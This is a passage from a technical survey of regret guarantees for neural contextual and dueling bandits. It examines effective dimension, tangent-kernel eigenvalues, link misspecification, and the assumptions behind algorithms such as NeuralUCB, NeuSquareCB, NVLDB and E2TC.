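The worst slope no longer multiplies √T, but it appears squared in the second term. It is squared because the known bound on the eluder dimension holds only for small errors, so the proof must set u² to about κ_μ. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound falls below the older d√T/κ_μ after about 90 million rounds with ten features and a largest gap of 5, and after about 30 trillion rounds with a largest gap of 10.

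SI-CDB's theorem does not yet give a useful bound for tangent-feature models. In a wide enough network, the linear functions of the tangent features contain the true reward, so the general theorem could apply. But Zhang and colleagues bound the complexity of a linear class by its number of features, which here would again be the number of weights, and a useful bound would need d̃ instead. The theorem also assumes that the learner minimizes the loss exactly and optimizes jointly over arms and reward functions. This is difficult for a real network, and the gradient-based approximation they suggest has no guarantee.

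### When the assumed link is wrong

Verma and colleagues write that their results hold for other links, such as the Gaussian curve of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, but this is true only if the learner knows the link and uses it in the loss. The bound is very sensitive to the tails of the curve. If we scale the Gaussian curve to have a slope of 1/4 at zero, an arm with a lead of 2 wins 89% of its duels, compared with 88% under the logistic curve. For a largest gap of 10, however, 1/κ_μ is 1.3 billion under the Gaussian curve, compared with 22,000 under the logistic curve.

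If the learner uses the wrong link function, the noise in the proof no longer averages to zero. If the assumed win rates are off by at most ε, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality these errors can add ε√T/κ_μ to the confidence radius. This adds a term of order ε√d̃·T/κ_μ to the regret bound, which then grows linearly with T.

For example, a judge who answers at random in 2% of duels picks the better arm with probability 0.01 + 0.98μ(gap), so ε is 0.01. With the constants in the table above, the extra term is 1.1 per round when the largest gap is 2 and 18 per round when it is 5, although the regret in a round can't exceed 5 in the second case.

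Random answers also undermine the variance weighting, because Bae and Lee's inequality requires the noise variance to be no larger than the slope used as the weight. At a gap of 10, the judge picks the worse arm in 1% of duels, so the variance is about 220 times the slope of the true curve.

The actual increase in regret may be much smaller than the linear term suggests, because the judge still prefers the better arm in every pair and the error in the assumed win rate falls to zero as the two rewards become equal. Close duels near the optimum therefore have almost none of this bias. But if preferences are cyclic, no reward function fits them under any increasing link.

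## When the effective dimension makes the bound sublinear

Most of the numerical examples so far held d̃ at 10, but d̃ depends on the number of rounds, T. The bound for NDB-UCB is of order d̃√T/κ_μ, so it is sublinear only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues assume that it does, and call this analogous to an eigenvalue condition that Bengs and colleagues use for linear duels. The analogy is loose because the linear condition requires the duels to cover every direction, whereas a small d̃ requires the contexts and arms to occupy few directions. The linear bound is also sublinear without its condition, which only improves it, but the neural bound eventually exceeds the trivial limit without a small d̃.

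### Which duels the log-determinant includes

Papers in this area use three related log-determinants, and it matters which one a bound contains. Suppose the three arms from the earlier dueling example are available in each of 100 rounds. The learner compares A with C five times and A with B five times, then compares A with itself in the other 90 rounds.

| Quantity | Duels included | Value in the example |
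|---|---|---|
| log(det V/det V₀) | those the learner plays | 2.4 |
| 2γ_T | the T most informative duels possible | 6.4 |
| d̃ | every pair of arms in every round | 8.5 |

The effective dimension d̃ depends on which contexts arrive but not on which duels the learner plays. The information gain γ_T depends on neither, because it is a maximum over the whole domain, including contexts that never arrive. If the contexts that arrive are all alike, γ_T can be much larger than d̃.

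*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) defines the effective dimension differently, as the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of the kernel matrix, so each direction counts as a fraction between 0 and 1. The paper cites a result that this sum agrees with the information gain up to logarithmic factors, so the choice of definition affects whether a bound is sublinear only in borderline cases.

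### A fixed λ0 makes d̃ proportional to T

The lemma that writes the reward as a linear function of the tangent features requires every eigenvalue of H to be at least λ0 > 0. The log-determinant is the sum of log(1 + s/λ) over the TK eigenvalues s of H, so

log det(I + H/λ) ≥ TK·log(1 + λ0/λ).

If λ0 is a fixed constant, the right-hand side is proportional to T. Zhou and colleagues' definition divides by log(1 + TK/λ), which hardly slows the growth. The assumption that makes the reward linear therefore makes d̃ too large for the bound to be sublinear.

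The same thing happens with duels. As shown earlier, the sum over all pairs in a round is K times the centered sum over its arms. In matrix form, H' = K·GPGᵀ, where G has the tangent features of all TK context-arm pairs as its columns and P subtracts each round's mean. P is a projection that keeps K − 1 dimensions per round, or T(K − 1) in total. The determinant identity from the NeuralUCB proof then gives

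d̃ = log det(I + (κ_μK/λ)·PGᵀGP).

In a wide network GᵀG is close to H, so apart from a finite-width error, each of the dimensions that P keeps contributes an eigenvalue of at least λ0. Hence

d̃ ≥ T(K − 1)·log(1 + κ_μKλ0/λ).

With T = 1,000, K = 5, λ = 1, λ0 = 0.1 and κ_μ = 0.105 (the slope for a largest gap of 2), d̃ is at least 4,000·log(1.0525), or about 205, while √T is about 32. The finite-width error that the proof allows could lower that minimum to 104. With d̃ = 205, δ = 0.05 and c₀ = 3.2, the bound for NDB-UCB is about 239,000 even if B is zero, although the regret can't exceed 2,000.

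Running more rounds does not bring the bound below the trivial limit of 2T. When d̃ is 0.205T, the bound is about 1.7·β·T, which is below 2T only if β is less than 1.2, and β always exceeds 23 here because it contains the term √(2 log(1/δ))/κ_μ.

### How λ0 behaves as contexts accumulate

The assumptions do not strictly contradict each other, because λ0 may shrink as T grows. In the example, it would have to fall below about 0.015 before the lower bound on d̃ dropped below √T, and this threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. (The width that the theorem requires grows as λ0 shrinks.)

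*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) shows how quickly the smallest eigenvalue falls as the number of contexts n grows, for a network with one hidden layer. For contexts drawn uniformly from the sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalue lies between the orders n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms. The table evaluates both expressions for 5,000 contexts, without the constants.

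| Dimension d | n^(−4/(d−1)) | n^(−2/(d−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

Karhadkar and colleagues show that the eigenvalue stays constant, up to logarithmic factors, exactly when d grows at least as fast as log n. For uniform contexts, high dimension therefore makes the linear representation easy to justify but also makes d̃ large. When d exceeds 9, n^(−4/(d−1)) falls more slowly than 1/√n, which is enough to prove that d̃ grows faster than √T for these contexts.

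A small λ0 does not show that d̃ is small, either. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that λ0 is at most a constant times the distance between the two closest contexts. Two nearly identical contexts can therefore push λ0 close to zero while the other eigenvalues, which contribute almost all of d̃, stay where they were.

### Linear lower bounds on the guarantees of NeuralUCB and NeuralTS

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proves theorems about this tension for the two earlier algorithms. The theorems give lower bounds on the algorithms' regret guarantees, not on the regret itself, although the proofs are headed "Ω(T) regret". NeuralUCB can therefore have low regret on a problem where its guarantee is useless.

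NeuralTS fixes λ between 1 and 2. For any reward function, Deb and colleagues show that its regret bound, leaving out constant factors, is at least

K·T^(3/2)·λ0/(2 + λ0).

With the values above, this is about 7,500, again more than the largest possible regret of 2,000.

NeuralUCB allows other values of λ. A larger λ reduces the log-determinant but increases the term √λ·B in the confidence radius. Deb and colleagues show that, for any λ, the bound is at least √K·T·‖**f**‖/√c, where **f** is the vector of all TK rewards and c is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the smallest. Their proof requires ‖**f**‖/√c to be at most 1. For the two-layer kernel, the eigenvalues of H sum to 1.5TK, so c is at most 1.5TK/λ0. If typical rewards do not shrink toward zero, ‖**f**‖ is of order √(TK), so with a fixed λ0 the bound is at least linear in T for every λ.

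The same trade-off appears for duels. The lower bound on d̃ gives a lower bound on the product of B√(λ/κ_μ) and √(Td̃). As λ grows, this bound approaches B·T·√(K(K − 1)λ0), which contains neither λ nor κ_μ.

Another of their theorems, which does not need λ0 to be fixed, states that the NeuralUCB bound is at least T√K/√2 for some reward function. The proof shows that the bound is at least ξ√K·T, where ξ is the smallest dot product between **f** and a unit eigenvector of H. Choosing an **f** at 45 degrees to every eigenvector then gives ξ = 1/√2.

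In more than two dimensions, **f** cannot be at 45 degrees to every eigenvector. The eigenvectors are orthogonal, so the squared cosines of the angles between **f** and all of them add up to 1. At 45 degrees each squared cosine is ½, so at most two eigenvectors can be at that angle to **f**. With 1,000 rounds and five arms there are 5,000 eigenvectors, and if **f** makes the same angle with each, that angle is 89.2 degrees.

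The conclusion still holds, because the proof uses dot products, not angles, and **f** can be as long as √(TK). Deb and colleagues remark that every dot product only needs to stay above a constant. Rewards between −1 and 1 can nearly meet this condition. If we add up the eigenvectors with random signs and divide by √(2 log(2TK)), some choice of signs keeps every reward in range. Every dot product then has size 0.23 for 5,000 eigenvectors. This value shrinks slowly as T grows, but the loss is smaller than the factor of √(TK) that the proof discards in another step.

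A reward function of this kind has no pattern for a learner to use. Suppose every round brings new contexts and each arm's reward is an independent coin flip between 1 and −1. Past rounds then give no information about the current arms, and with five arms any algorithm loses 0.94 per round on average. No valid regret bound that covers all bounded rewards can therefore be sublinear. The NeuralUCB bound is consistent with this because B grows at least as fast as √T for such rewards. This worst case is due to the difficulty of the problem, whereas the theorems that hold for any reward and a fixed λ0 show a weakness in the analysis.

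### The rate on a sphere

Kassraie and Krause rule out rewards with no pattern by assuming that f has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which keeps B constant. They then prove that the tangent kernel's information gain γ_T on the sphere in d dimensions is at most of order T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors.

The exponent comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. The kernel has about k^(d−2) components of frequency k, each with an eigenvalue of order k^(−d), so the i-th largest eigenvalue is of order i^(−d/(d−1)). For T points spread over the sphere, the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is roughly T times as large. A direction adds noticeably to the log-determinant only if its eigenvalue exceeds λ, which holds for roughly the first T^((d−1)/d) directions. Since this is fewer than T, λ0 cannot stay constant on a sphere of fixed dimension, though it may decline very slowly.

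A bound of order γ_T√T is then of order T^((3d−2)/(2d)). This is T when d = 2 and T^1.4 when d = 10, so the bound is vacuous for every d ≥ 2 unless the contexts have special structure. In Verma and colleagues' simulations, every arm has five new features drawn uniformly at random in every round. If we scale these contexts to length 1, as the theorem requires, they fill the sphere, and d̃ should grow roughly as T^0.8. The regret bound then grows as T^1.3, so it can't explain why the neural algorithms did well in those simulations.

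One factor of √γ_T comes from the confidence radius, which must allow for the learner choosing arms based on earlier rewards. Kassraie and Krause remove it with a "Sup" variant of their algorithm, a construction earlier authors had used for linear and kernel bandits. The learner explores at random in some rounds. In the others, it computes its confidence bounds only from earlier exploration rounds. Given the contexts, the rewards in those exploration rounds are independent, so a radius that grows only logarithmically is enough. With 10,000 rounds, five arms and δ = 0.05, the radius multiplier is 5.4.

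The regret bound is then of order √(Tγ_T), which is T^((2d−1)/(2d)). This is sublinear for every d and every sequence of contexts, but the exponent is close to 1 when d is large. The bound on the average regret falls as T^(−1/(2d)), so halving it takes 2^(2d) times as many rounds. That factor is 1,048,576 for d = 10 and has 2,467 digits for d = 4,096. With d = 10, a bound of 0.5 after 1,000 rounds would reach 0.25 after about a billion.

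The plain algorithm achieves the same rate if the reward function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel, because Bayesian inference then gives narrow confidence intervals directly. But such functions almost never have a finite norm in the kernel's function space, so this assumption does not generalize the usual one. Kassraie and Krause also analyze a two-layer convolutional network, which lowers the regret bound by a factor of d^((d−1)/(2d)), or 2.8 for d = 10, but leaves the exponent unchanged.

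### Smoother activation functions

ReLU has a kink at zero, which is why the kernel's eigenvalues fall so slowly. Salgia and colleagues study the activations max(z, 0)^s, where s = 1 is ReLU and larger values of s are smoother. For these they prove regret of order

T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4)).

| Smoothness s | Regret for d = 10 | Factor in rounds that halves average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | T^0.95 | 1,048,576 |
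| 2 | T^0.875 | 256 |
| 3 | T^0.82 | 49 |
| 10 | T^0.66 | 7.7 |

As s grows, the exponent approaches ½ and the factor approaches 4. However, a smoother kernel also has a smaller function space. Salgia and colleagues match their rate to that of the standard Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter s − ½. A reward with sharp changes may have a moderate norm for ReLU but an infinite one for s = 3. The smoothness must also grow with the dimension to keep the factor small. For d = 4,096 and s = 10, halving the average regret still takes about 2^433 times as many rounds.

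These rates assume a radius without a √γ_T factor. In a bound of order γ_T√T, such as that of Verma and colleagues, the exponent of T is below 1 only if s exceeds d/2. With ten features, s must be 6 or more.

Salgia and colleagues also report that Sup variants perform poorly in practice because they explore too much. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, uses lower as well as upper confidence bounds to limit exploration, and in their experiments it outperformed NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and the Sup variant of Kassraie and Krause.

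### Kernel methods for preferences

For kernel methods, the information gain γ_T grows at the same rate with duels as with single arms. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the kernel on pairs has exactly twice the eigenvalues of the kernel on single arms, so the rate on the sphere also applies to duels. The paper names the neural tangent kernel as one of the cases in which earlier preference bounds of order γ_T√T can be vacuous.

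The MR-LPF algorithm achieves regret of order √(γ_T·T) by grouping duels into rounds. For a total of 10,000 duels, the first three rounds last 100, 1,000 and about 3,160 duels. Within a round, the learner always compares the pair of remaining arms it is most uncertain about. This uncertainty depends on which pairs the learner has compared but not on which arm won, so the outcomes cannot influence which duels come next in that round. At the end of the round, the learner fits the reward function to that round's duels and discards every arm that another arm beats with high confidence. Because the outcomes did not influence the choice of duels, the confidence radius does not need the factor √γ_T.

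Discarding arms also limits saturation. After the first round, the remaining arms are close enough in reward that the proof can replace the worst slope, κ_μ, with 1/6, the slope at a win rate of 79%. The radius of the first round still depends on κ_μ, and the bound holds only once T exceeds a constant. Like Bae and Lee, Kayal and colleagues measure regret in win probability instead of latent reward.

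MR-LPF needs a fixed set of arms. In a contextual problem, the most uncertain pair may not be available in the current round, and an arm that is bad in one context may be the best in another. Saha and Gopalan's staged algorithm handles changing contexts when the reward is linear, and the Sup variant of Kassraie and Krause does so for neural networks when the learner observes rewards directly. Combining the two might give a dueling bound of order √(d̃T)/κ_μ for tangent features. The proof would have to show that the confidence bounds for the logistic loss also become narrower when the outcomes are independent of the choice of duels. Kayal and colleagues prove this for a fixed kernel, so what remains is mostly to control the error from the network's finite width.

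A better exponent does not guarantee lower regret over a realistic number of rounds. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* analyzes an algorithm that draws two random reward functions from an approximate posterior and compares their best arms. The algorithm's regret bound is of order γ_T√T, like NDB-UCB's. Yet its cumulative regret was well below that of MR-LPF, whose bound has the better exponent, over 300 duels on a synthetic function and over 800 duels among 63 catalyst compositions.

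In those experiments MaxMinLCB, an older algorithm with a bound of order γ_T√T, did about as well as the new one. Kayal and colleagues had found that MR-LPF has lower regret than MaxMinLCB on every problem they tried, including a choice among 275 restaurants represented by 32-dimensional text embeddings. The results may differ because MR-LPF explores heavily in early rounds and makes up for the added regret only later. *A Finite Time Analysis* does report that MR-LPF's regret per duel was competitive by the end of the synthetic test.

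### Contexts that would keep d̃ small

The rates above describe contexts that fill a sphere, and real contexts may be much simpler. The clearest case is a fixed pool of arms that returns in every round. With N arms, all the differences together span at most N − 1 directions, so d̃ grows only logarithmically with T and the bound is sublinear. (As before, listing each repeated context once keeps the lemma valid.)

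It may still take a very long time for the bound to become informative. For 50 arms whose feature vectors are at right angles to each other, the two-layer kernel gives

d̃ = 49·log(1 + 6.2T),

with λ = 1 and κ_μ = 0.105. This is about 540 after 10,000 rounds. With B = 2 and the other constants as before, the bound falls below the trivial limit after about 390 million duels. A pool of 50 arms has only 1,225 pairs, so by then the learner could have compared each pair more than 300,000 times.

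If new contexts keep arriving but lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the dimension of the subspace replaces d in the rate. This may not make the bound sublinear, because even for a three-dimensional subspace γ_T√T is of order T^1.17.

The effective dimension d̃ can also be small when the contexts form tight clusters. If every context's tangent features lie within a squared distance r of one of a few cluster centers, the deviations from those centers add at most 2TKr/λ to log det(I + H/λ). With a million rounds, five arms and λ = 1, this bound is below √T only if r is less than 0.0001. Because ReLU has a kink, the squared distance between two inputs' tangent features is proportional to the angle between the inputs when that angle is small. In the two-layer kernel, r = 0.0001 corresponds to an angle of about 0.02 degrees. The estimate is crude, and d̃ may be small for much looser clusters,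 but contexts that look nearly identical can still count as separate directions.

The duels that the learner plays may also be simpler than the full set of candidates. A bound that uses log(det V/det V₀) in place of d̃ would reflect this, but a fixed λ0 causes the same problem here. Differences from separate rounds involve separate context-arm pairs, so N duels between distinct arms give

log(det V/det V₀) ≥ N·log(1 + 2κ_μλ0/λ),

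again up to finite-width error. In the example with λ0 = 0.1, a thousand such duels give at least 21, compared with 205 for d̃. This is ten times smaller, but still proportional to the number of duels. It would grow more slowly than T only if the learner dueled an arm against itself in nearly every round, and the large β that the theorem prescribes makes that unlikely.

One could find out whether real contexts are simple enough by embedding a large sample of prompts and answers, computing the tangent features and looking at the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−a), with a > 1, about T^(1/a) directions matter after T rounds, so d̃√T is sublinear only if a > 2. For the ReLU kernel and uniform contexts, a is d/(d − 1), which is barely above 1 in high dimensions. Kassraie and Krause tracked the information gain of their algorithm on MNIST, a set of images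 of handwritten digits. The spectrum could be quite different for text embeddings or for a pretrained network's gradients.

### A linear reward in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a developer keeps a language model fixed and learns only a linear function of its 4,096-dimensional embeddings, scaled to length 1. If the true reward is linear in these embeddings, this is about the most favorable case for the theory, because the features never change and there is no linearization error.

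If we set d̃ to 4,096, one for each direction, and use κ_μ = 0.105, λ = 1, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and c₀ = 4, the NDB-UCB bound falls below the trivial limit of 2T after about 7 billion comparisons. Comparing d̃√T/κ_μ alone with 2T gives 380 million. The bound is therefore informative only after on the order of a billion comparisons.

Even this is optimistic, because d̃ also contains a logarithm for each direction. With two arms per round and differences of squared length 2 that spread evenly over all directions,

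d̃ = 4,096·log(1 + 2κ_μT/(4,096λ)).

By the time the bound becomes informative, d̃ has risen to about 76,000, and the number of comparisons to 2.4 trillion.

Learning 4,096 weights does not in itself require 380 million duels. If a staged algorithm has regret √(dT)/κ_μ, it needs about 93,000 by the same calculation, which ignores constants and logarithms. The extra factor of d in the larger number comes from the wider confidence radius that the proof uses when the learner chooses its duels adaptively.

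Training all the weights adds tangent features to those of the last layer. For the same contexts, λ and κ_μ, the added features can only increase d̃, and the number of directions can exceed 4,096.

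## Guarantees for neural rewards that avoid the effective dimension

Some neural bandit theorems have no d̃ in their regret bounds, but they still need some other restriction on the reward. Every algorithm has linear regret when rewards follow no pattern, as in the coin-flip example, so a valid bound must contain some quantity that is large for such rewards.

### Turning regression errors into regret

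In online regression, a learner receives an input, predicts the outcome and then observes it. Deb and colleagues combine a neural version of this with SquareCB, an algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin published in 2020. SquareCB needs predictions but no estimate of their uncertainty. Let ŷ_a be the predicted reward of arm a, and let b be the arm with the highest prediction. Under inverse gap weighting, the learner plays every other arm a with probability

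p_a = 1/(K + γ(ŷ_b − ŷ_a))

and plays b with the remaining probability. A larger γ means less exploration, as the table shows for three arms.

| γ | Arm with prediction 0.8 | Arm with prediction 0.6 | Arm with prediction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 94% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

To see why this works, write the regret of playing a instead of the best arm a⋆ as

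f(a⋆) − f(a) = [f(a⋆) − ŷ_a⋆] − [ŷ_b − ŷ_a⋆] + [ŷ_b − ŷ_a] + [ŷ_a − f(a)].

The third bracket averages at most (K − 1)/γ, because the learner plays an arm with predicted gap g less than 1/(γg) of the time. The first bracket is a prediction error e, and e is at most (γ/4)·p_a⋆·e² + 1/(γp_a⋆). If a⋆ is not b, the last term equals K/γ plus the second bracket, which therefore cancels. (If a⋆ is b, the second bracket is zero and the last term is at most K/γ.) Treating the fourth bracket in the same way gives an expected regret per round of at most

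2K/γ + (γ/2)·(expected squared error at the arm played).

Summing over T rounds and choosing the best γ gives a regret bound of 2√(KTQ), where Q is the expected total squared error. If the network badly underestimates an arm, the learner still plays that arm often enough for the error to contribute to Q.

The remaining step is to bound Q. Standard results for online gradient descent give a bound of order √T, and hence regret of order √K·T^(3/4). For linear models with p features, Q is of order p log(T/p), which is too large to be useful if p is the number of weights in a wide network. Deb and colleagues state that Q is of order log T for wide networks, regardless of p and d̃. Their algorithm NeuSquareCB would then have regret of order √(KT), up to logarithms.

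A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses a logistic loss and a modified weighting. Its stated regret bound is of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best policy. With five arms, 10,000 rounds and a best policy that loses 0.01 per round, √(KL*) is 22, compared with 224 for √(KT). But the regression theorem behind this bound requires every outcome to lie between z and 1 − z for some z > 0, so L* is at least zT and the improvement over √(KT) is at most a factor of 1/√z. The condition also excludes duels, whose outcomes are 0 or 1.

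### A unique minimum from a random perturbation

Online gradient descent achieves regret of order log T when the loss curves upward in every direction. The loss on one observation does not, since many weight vectors fit that observation perfectly. Deb and colleagues therefore add a random term to the network's prediction,

c·Σ (θ − θ0)ⱼεⱼ/m^(1/4),

where each εⱼ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. This term averages to zero, but its square does not, so the expected squared loss gains c²‖θ − θ0‖²/(2√m). On average, the perturbation is therefore a ridge penalty that weakens with width, and it gives the expected loss a unique minimum in the lazy limit. The algorithm approximates the expectation with on the order of log m random draws.

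The proof combines the unique minimum with quadratic growth, which means that the loss at distance r from the minimum is at least qr²/2 above its minimum value, where q is a constant that does not shrink with width. In a wide network, a unique minimum is incompatible with quadratic growth for such a q. Suppose the prediction for the current input depends on one weight but not on another. Changing the second weight by 1 raises the loss only through the penalty, by c²/(2√m), so q can be at most c²/√m. The regression bound is of order (log T)/q, so it is at least of order √m·log T, which exceeds T at the widths the theorem requires. Deb and colleagues point out this problem for strong convexity and introduce quadratic growth to avoid it.

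The coin-flip example shows that the gap affects the result as well as the proof. If the context dimension grows with log T, λ0 stays constant up to logarithmic factors, and the theorem's conditions can all hold. Any algorithm still has linear regret on coin-flip rewards, so the √(KT) bound can't hold for every bounded reward, although the theorem states that it does.

The reduction from bandits to regression remains valid. In the lazy limit, known bounds for online ridge regression on the tangent features imply that Q is of order d̃ + B², up to logarithms. The regret is then of order √(KT(d̃ + B²)), which is sublinear if d̃ grows more slowly than T and B stays bounded. This bound is smaller than NeuralUCB's by a factor of about √d̃, much like the bounds for the Sup variants, but it still depends on d̃.

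The theorem for NeuSquareCB also relies on the assumptions behind lazy training. It requires a positive λ0 and a width polynomial in T, and after every step the algorithm projects the weights back into a ball around θ0 whose radius does not grow with width. In the main experiments, Deb and colleagues ran both algorithms without the perturbation, and NeuFastCB in particular had lower regret than earlier neural methods. These results support inverse gap weighting as an exploration rule but do not test the theorem.

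*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proves a corresponding reduction for duels. Its algorithm, MinMaxDB, predicts how likely each arm is to beat each other arm, and its regret is again of order √(KTQ). The paper measures regret in win probability, so κ_μ does not appear in the bound, though converting to latent reward can introduce a factor of 1/κ_μ. The reduction allows cyclic preferences. The paper's examples cover finite and linear classes of preference functions, not neural networks, so a neural version would still need a valid bound on Q.

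*EE-Net* (Ban, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exploration bonus with a second network, which learns how much the first network's estimate of an arm may understate its reward. Its stated regret is of order √(T log T), without d̃. Deb and colleagues object that the analysis needs independent contexts from a fixed distribution and that the algorithm has to store every past network. The analysis also assumes a positive λ0. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (Terekhov, 2025) adds that even the arms within a context must be independent, which rules out ordinary classification tasks. Independence alone can't replace a condition on the reward, because contexts drawn independently from a huge pool can still have rewards assigned by coin flip. The EE-Net theorem applies to observed rewards, not duels.

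### Exploring only in the last layer

Another way to avoid d̃ is to measure uncertainty only in the last layer. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) does this with Neural-LinUCB. The hidden layers turn each arm into d features, and the learner fits a linear reward to them by ridge regression and computes the usual bonus from a d × d matrix. It retrains the hidden layers every H rounds. On one dataset, Neural-LinUCB took 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB, and had lower regret.

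The learned features may be unable to represent the reward, so the bound has two terms. Up to logarithms and factors of depth, it is of order

d√T + ℓ·d^(5/2)·T·Δ/m^(1/6), with Δ = √((**f** − **h**)ᵀH⁻¹(**f** − **h**)).

Here **f** contains the true rewards of all TK pairs, **h** contains the network's predictions for them, and ℓ bounds how fast the gradients of the learned features change with the input. If Δ and ℓ are constants and m is at least T³, the second term is of order √T.

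Δ has the same form as the norm bound B, applied to the prediction errors instead of the rewards. Keeping Δ constant can be a very strong assumption. If the contexts are nearly orthogonal, H is close to a multiple of the identity, and Δ² is proportional to the sum of squared errors over all arms and rounds. If that sum stays bounded, then by Cauchy-Schwarz the learner can get regret of order √T without exploring, by always playing the arm with the highest prediction.

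The assumption that ℓ is constant conflicts with a fixed λ0. For any two contexts, the eigenvalue condition implies that their tangent features are at least √(2λ0) apart, up to finite-width error. The gradients are √m times longer than these features, and two inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so ℓ must be at least √(λ0m/2). The error term then grows as m^(1/3). With T = 1,000, m = T³ and λ0 = 0.1, ℓ/m^(1/6) is more than 200, which makes the bound vacuous unless Δ is tiny.

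The theorem also requires such small gradient steps that the hidden layers hardly train. The features start at zero, and the bound on the weights' movement keeps the features at order 1/T or smaller. The learner's d × d matrix then stays close to λI, so the uncertainties barely fall. For the 783-second run, the theorem's step size would be about 10^(−34) if its unspecified constant is 1, while Xu and colleagues used 10^(−5). Their experiments therefore involve much more feature learning than the theorem allows.

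*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* extends this approach to duels. Its algorithm, NVLDB, builds the matrix from differences between the two arms' last-layer features and fits the last layer by maximum likelihood. The loss and the matrix both weight each duel by 1/σ̂², where σ̂² is the estimated variance of the outcome, with a floor to prevent extreme weights. The regret bound is of order

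√(dT) + d√(Σσ_t²) + d³·T·Δ^(4/3)/m^(1/6),

where σ_t² is the true variance in round t. Without the weighting, the first two terms become d√T. The theorem again takes Δ to be constant, now with m at least of order T⁶, and it has the same conflict between a positive λ0 and slowly changing gradients. The order of the bound also hides a factor of 1/κ_μ in the exploration bonus.

Under Bradley-Terry, the variance-dependent second term brings little benefit in the long run, because sublinear regret makes nearly all duels close. The variance is then near ¼, and the term approaches d√T/2.

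The weighting can also make the estimates worse. NVLDB gives nearly certain outcomes more weight, whereas Bae and Lee give them less in their matrix. Inverse-variance weights are standard in linear regression, but the logistic likelihood already accounts for the variance. Suppose the reward has one unknown parameter, equal to 1, and the learner has 100 duels with a feature difference of 1 and 100 with a difference of 5. If the floor has no effect, the variance of the estimate is about 0.028 with ordinary maximum likelihood and 0.056 with the weighted version. NVLDB still had lower regret than Verma and colleagues' algorithms on three synthetic rewards. On a dataset where the better arm always wins, weighting lowered its reported regret after 200 rounds from 0.199 to 0.017.

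### Starting from pretrained weights

The recent neural bandit bounds for delayed rewards, ensembles and the selection of sampled answers all keep the tangent kernel and d̃. Terekhov drops lazy training instead. His algorithm, Explore Twice then Commit (E2TC), starts from a pretrained network of any width and learns from observed rewards:

1. Play random arms for T₁ rounds and fit a new last layer by ridge regression, with the pretrained features frozen.
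2. Play random arms for another T₂ rounds and train all the weights by stochastic gradient descent.
3. Average the weights from the second stage and play the arm with the highest prediction in every remaining round.

After the second stage, the squared prediction error is of order 1/√T₂. Each greedy choice then incurs regret of at most K times the square root of this error, which is of order K/T₂^(1/4). Exploration adds regret of order T₂, and the greedy rounds add regret of order KT/T₂^(1/4). Setting these equal gives T₂ = (KT)^(4/5), so the total regret is also of order (KT)^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors. With five arms and a million rounds, the learner would explore for about 229,000 rounds. Halving the bound on average regret takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with about a million times as many for the ReLU kernel on a ten-dimensional sphere.

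This rate requires a small last layer. For a fixed number of arms, the cases are as follows.

| Last-layer dimension d | Order of the regret bound | Range of d for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| at most T^(2/5) | T^(4/5) | up to 251 |
| between T^(2/5) and T | (dT²)^(1/3) | 251 to 1 million |
| T or more | not sublinear | 1 million or more |

For a language model with 4,096 features in its last layer, the T^(4/5) rate begins after about a billion rounds. At a million rounds, the middle row gives a regret bound of 160,000, or 0.16 per round, if we ignore constants and logarithms. The last row reflects a limit of this analysis and doesn't prove that every algorithm fails.

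The theorem assumes independent contexts and a true reward that the network can represent exactly, with weights θ* below the last layer. It also assumes that the expected squared loss is convex within a distance ε_c < 1 of the true weights, and that the pretrained weights θ0 are good enough to satisfy

2dε₀² + ‖θ0 − θ*‖² < ε_c².

Here ε₀ is the root-mean-square error in the reward when the true last layer uses the pretrained features. With d = 4,096, ε₀ must be below 0.011. If the condition holds, enough data in the first stage puts the weights inside the convex region, and a small learning rate keeps them there with high probability. The gradients can change during training, so this proof allows feature learning.

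Local convexity is also a restrictive assumption. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden unit and weights v and w outputs w·max(vx, 0). If the output at x = 1 should be 1, the weights (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) both fit perfectly, but their midpoint gives 1.009. The loss is therefore positive at the midpoint, where a convex loss would be zero. Terekhov notes that the weights of any ReLU network can be rescaled like this without changing its output, and suggests replacing convexity with a weaker condition that allows curved sets of minima.

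If the learner keeps the pretrained features frozen throughout, the analysis needs no convexity assumption, but the regret bound gains a term of order ε₀√d·KT. With ε₀ = 0.001, d = 4,096 and five arms, this term adds 0.32 per round, up to a constant factor, and more data does not reduce that amount.

Terekhov pretrained a network on handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then used it in a bandit problem with digits 5 to 9. A greedy learner with frozen features reached a success rate of only about 65%. Greedy learners that trained all the weights had the lowest regret, below that of E2TC, and starting from the pretrained weights helped slightly.

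Terekhov does not extend the theorem to duels. An extension would have to replace the ridge step with logistic regression on feature differences and prove that this also brings the weights into the convex region. Saturated duels would make the proof harder.

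## The width the proofs require and the networks that were run

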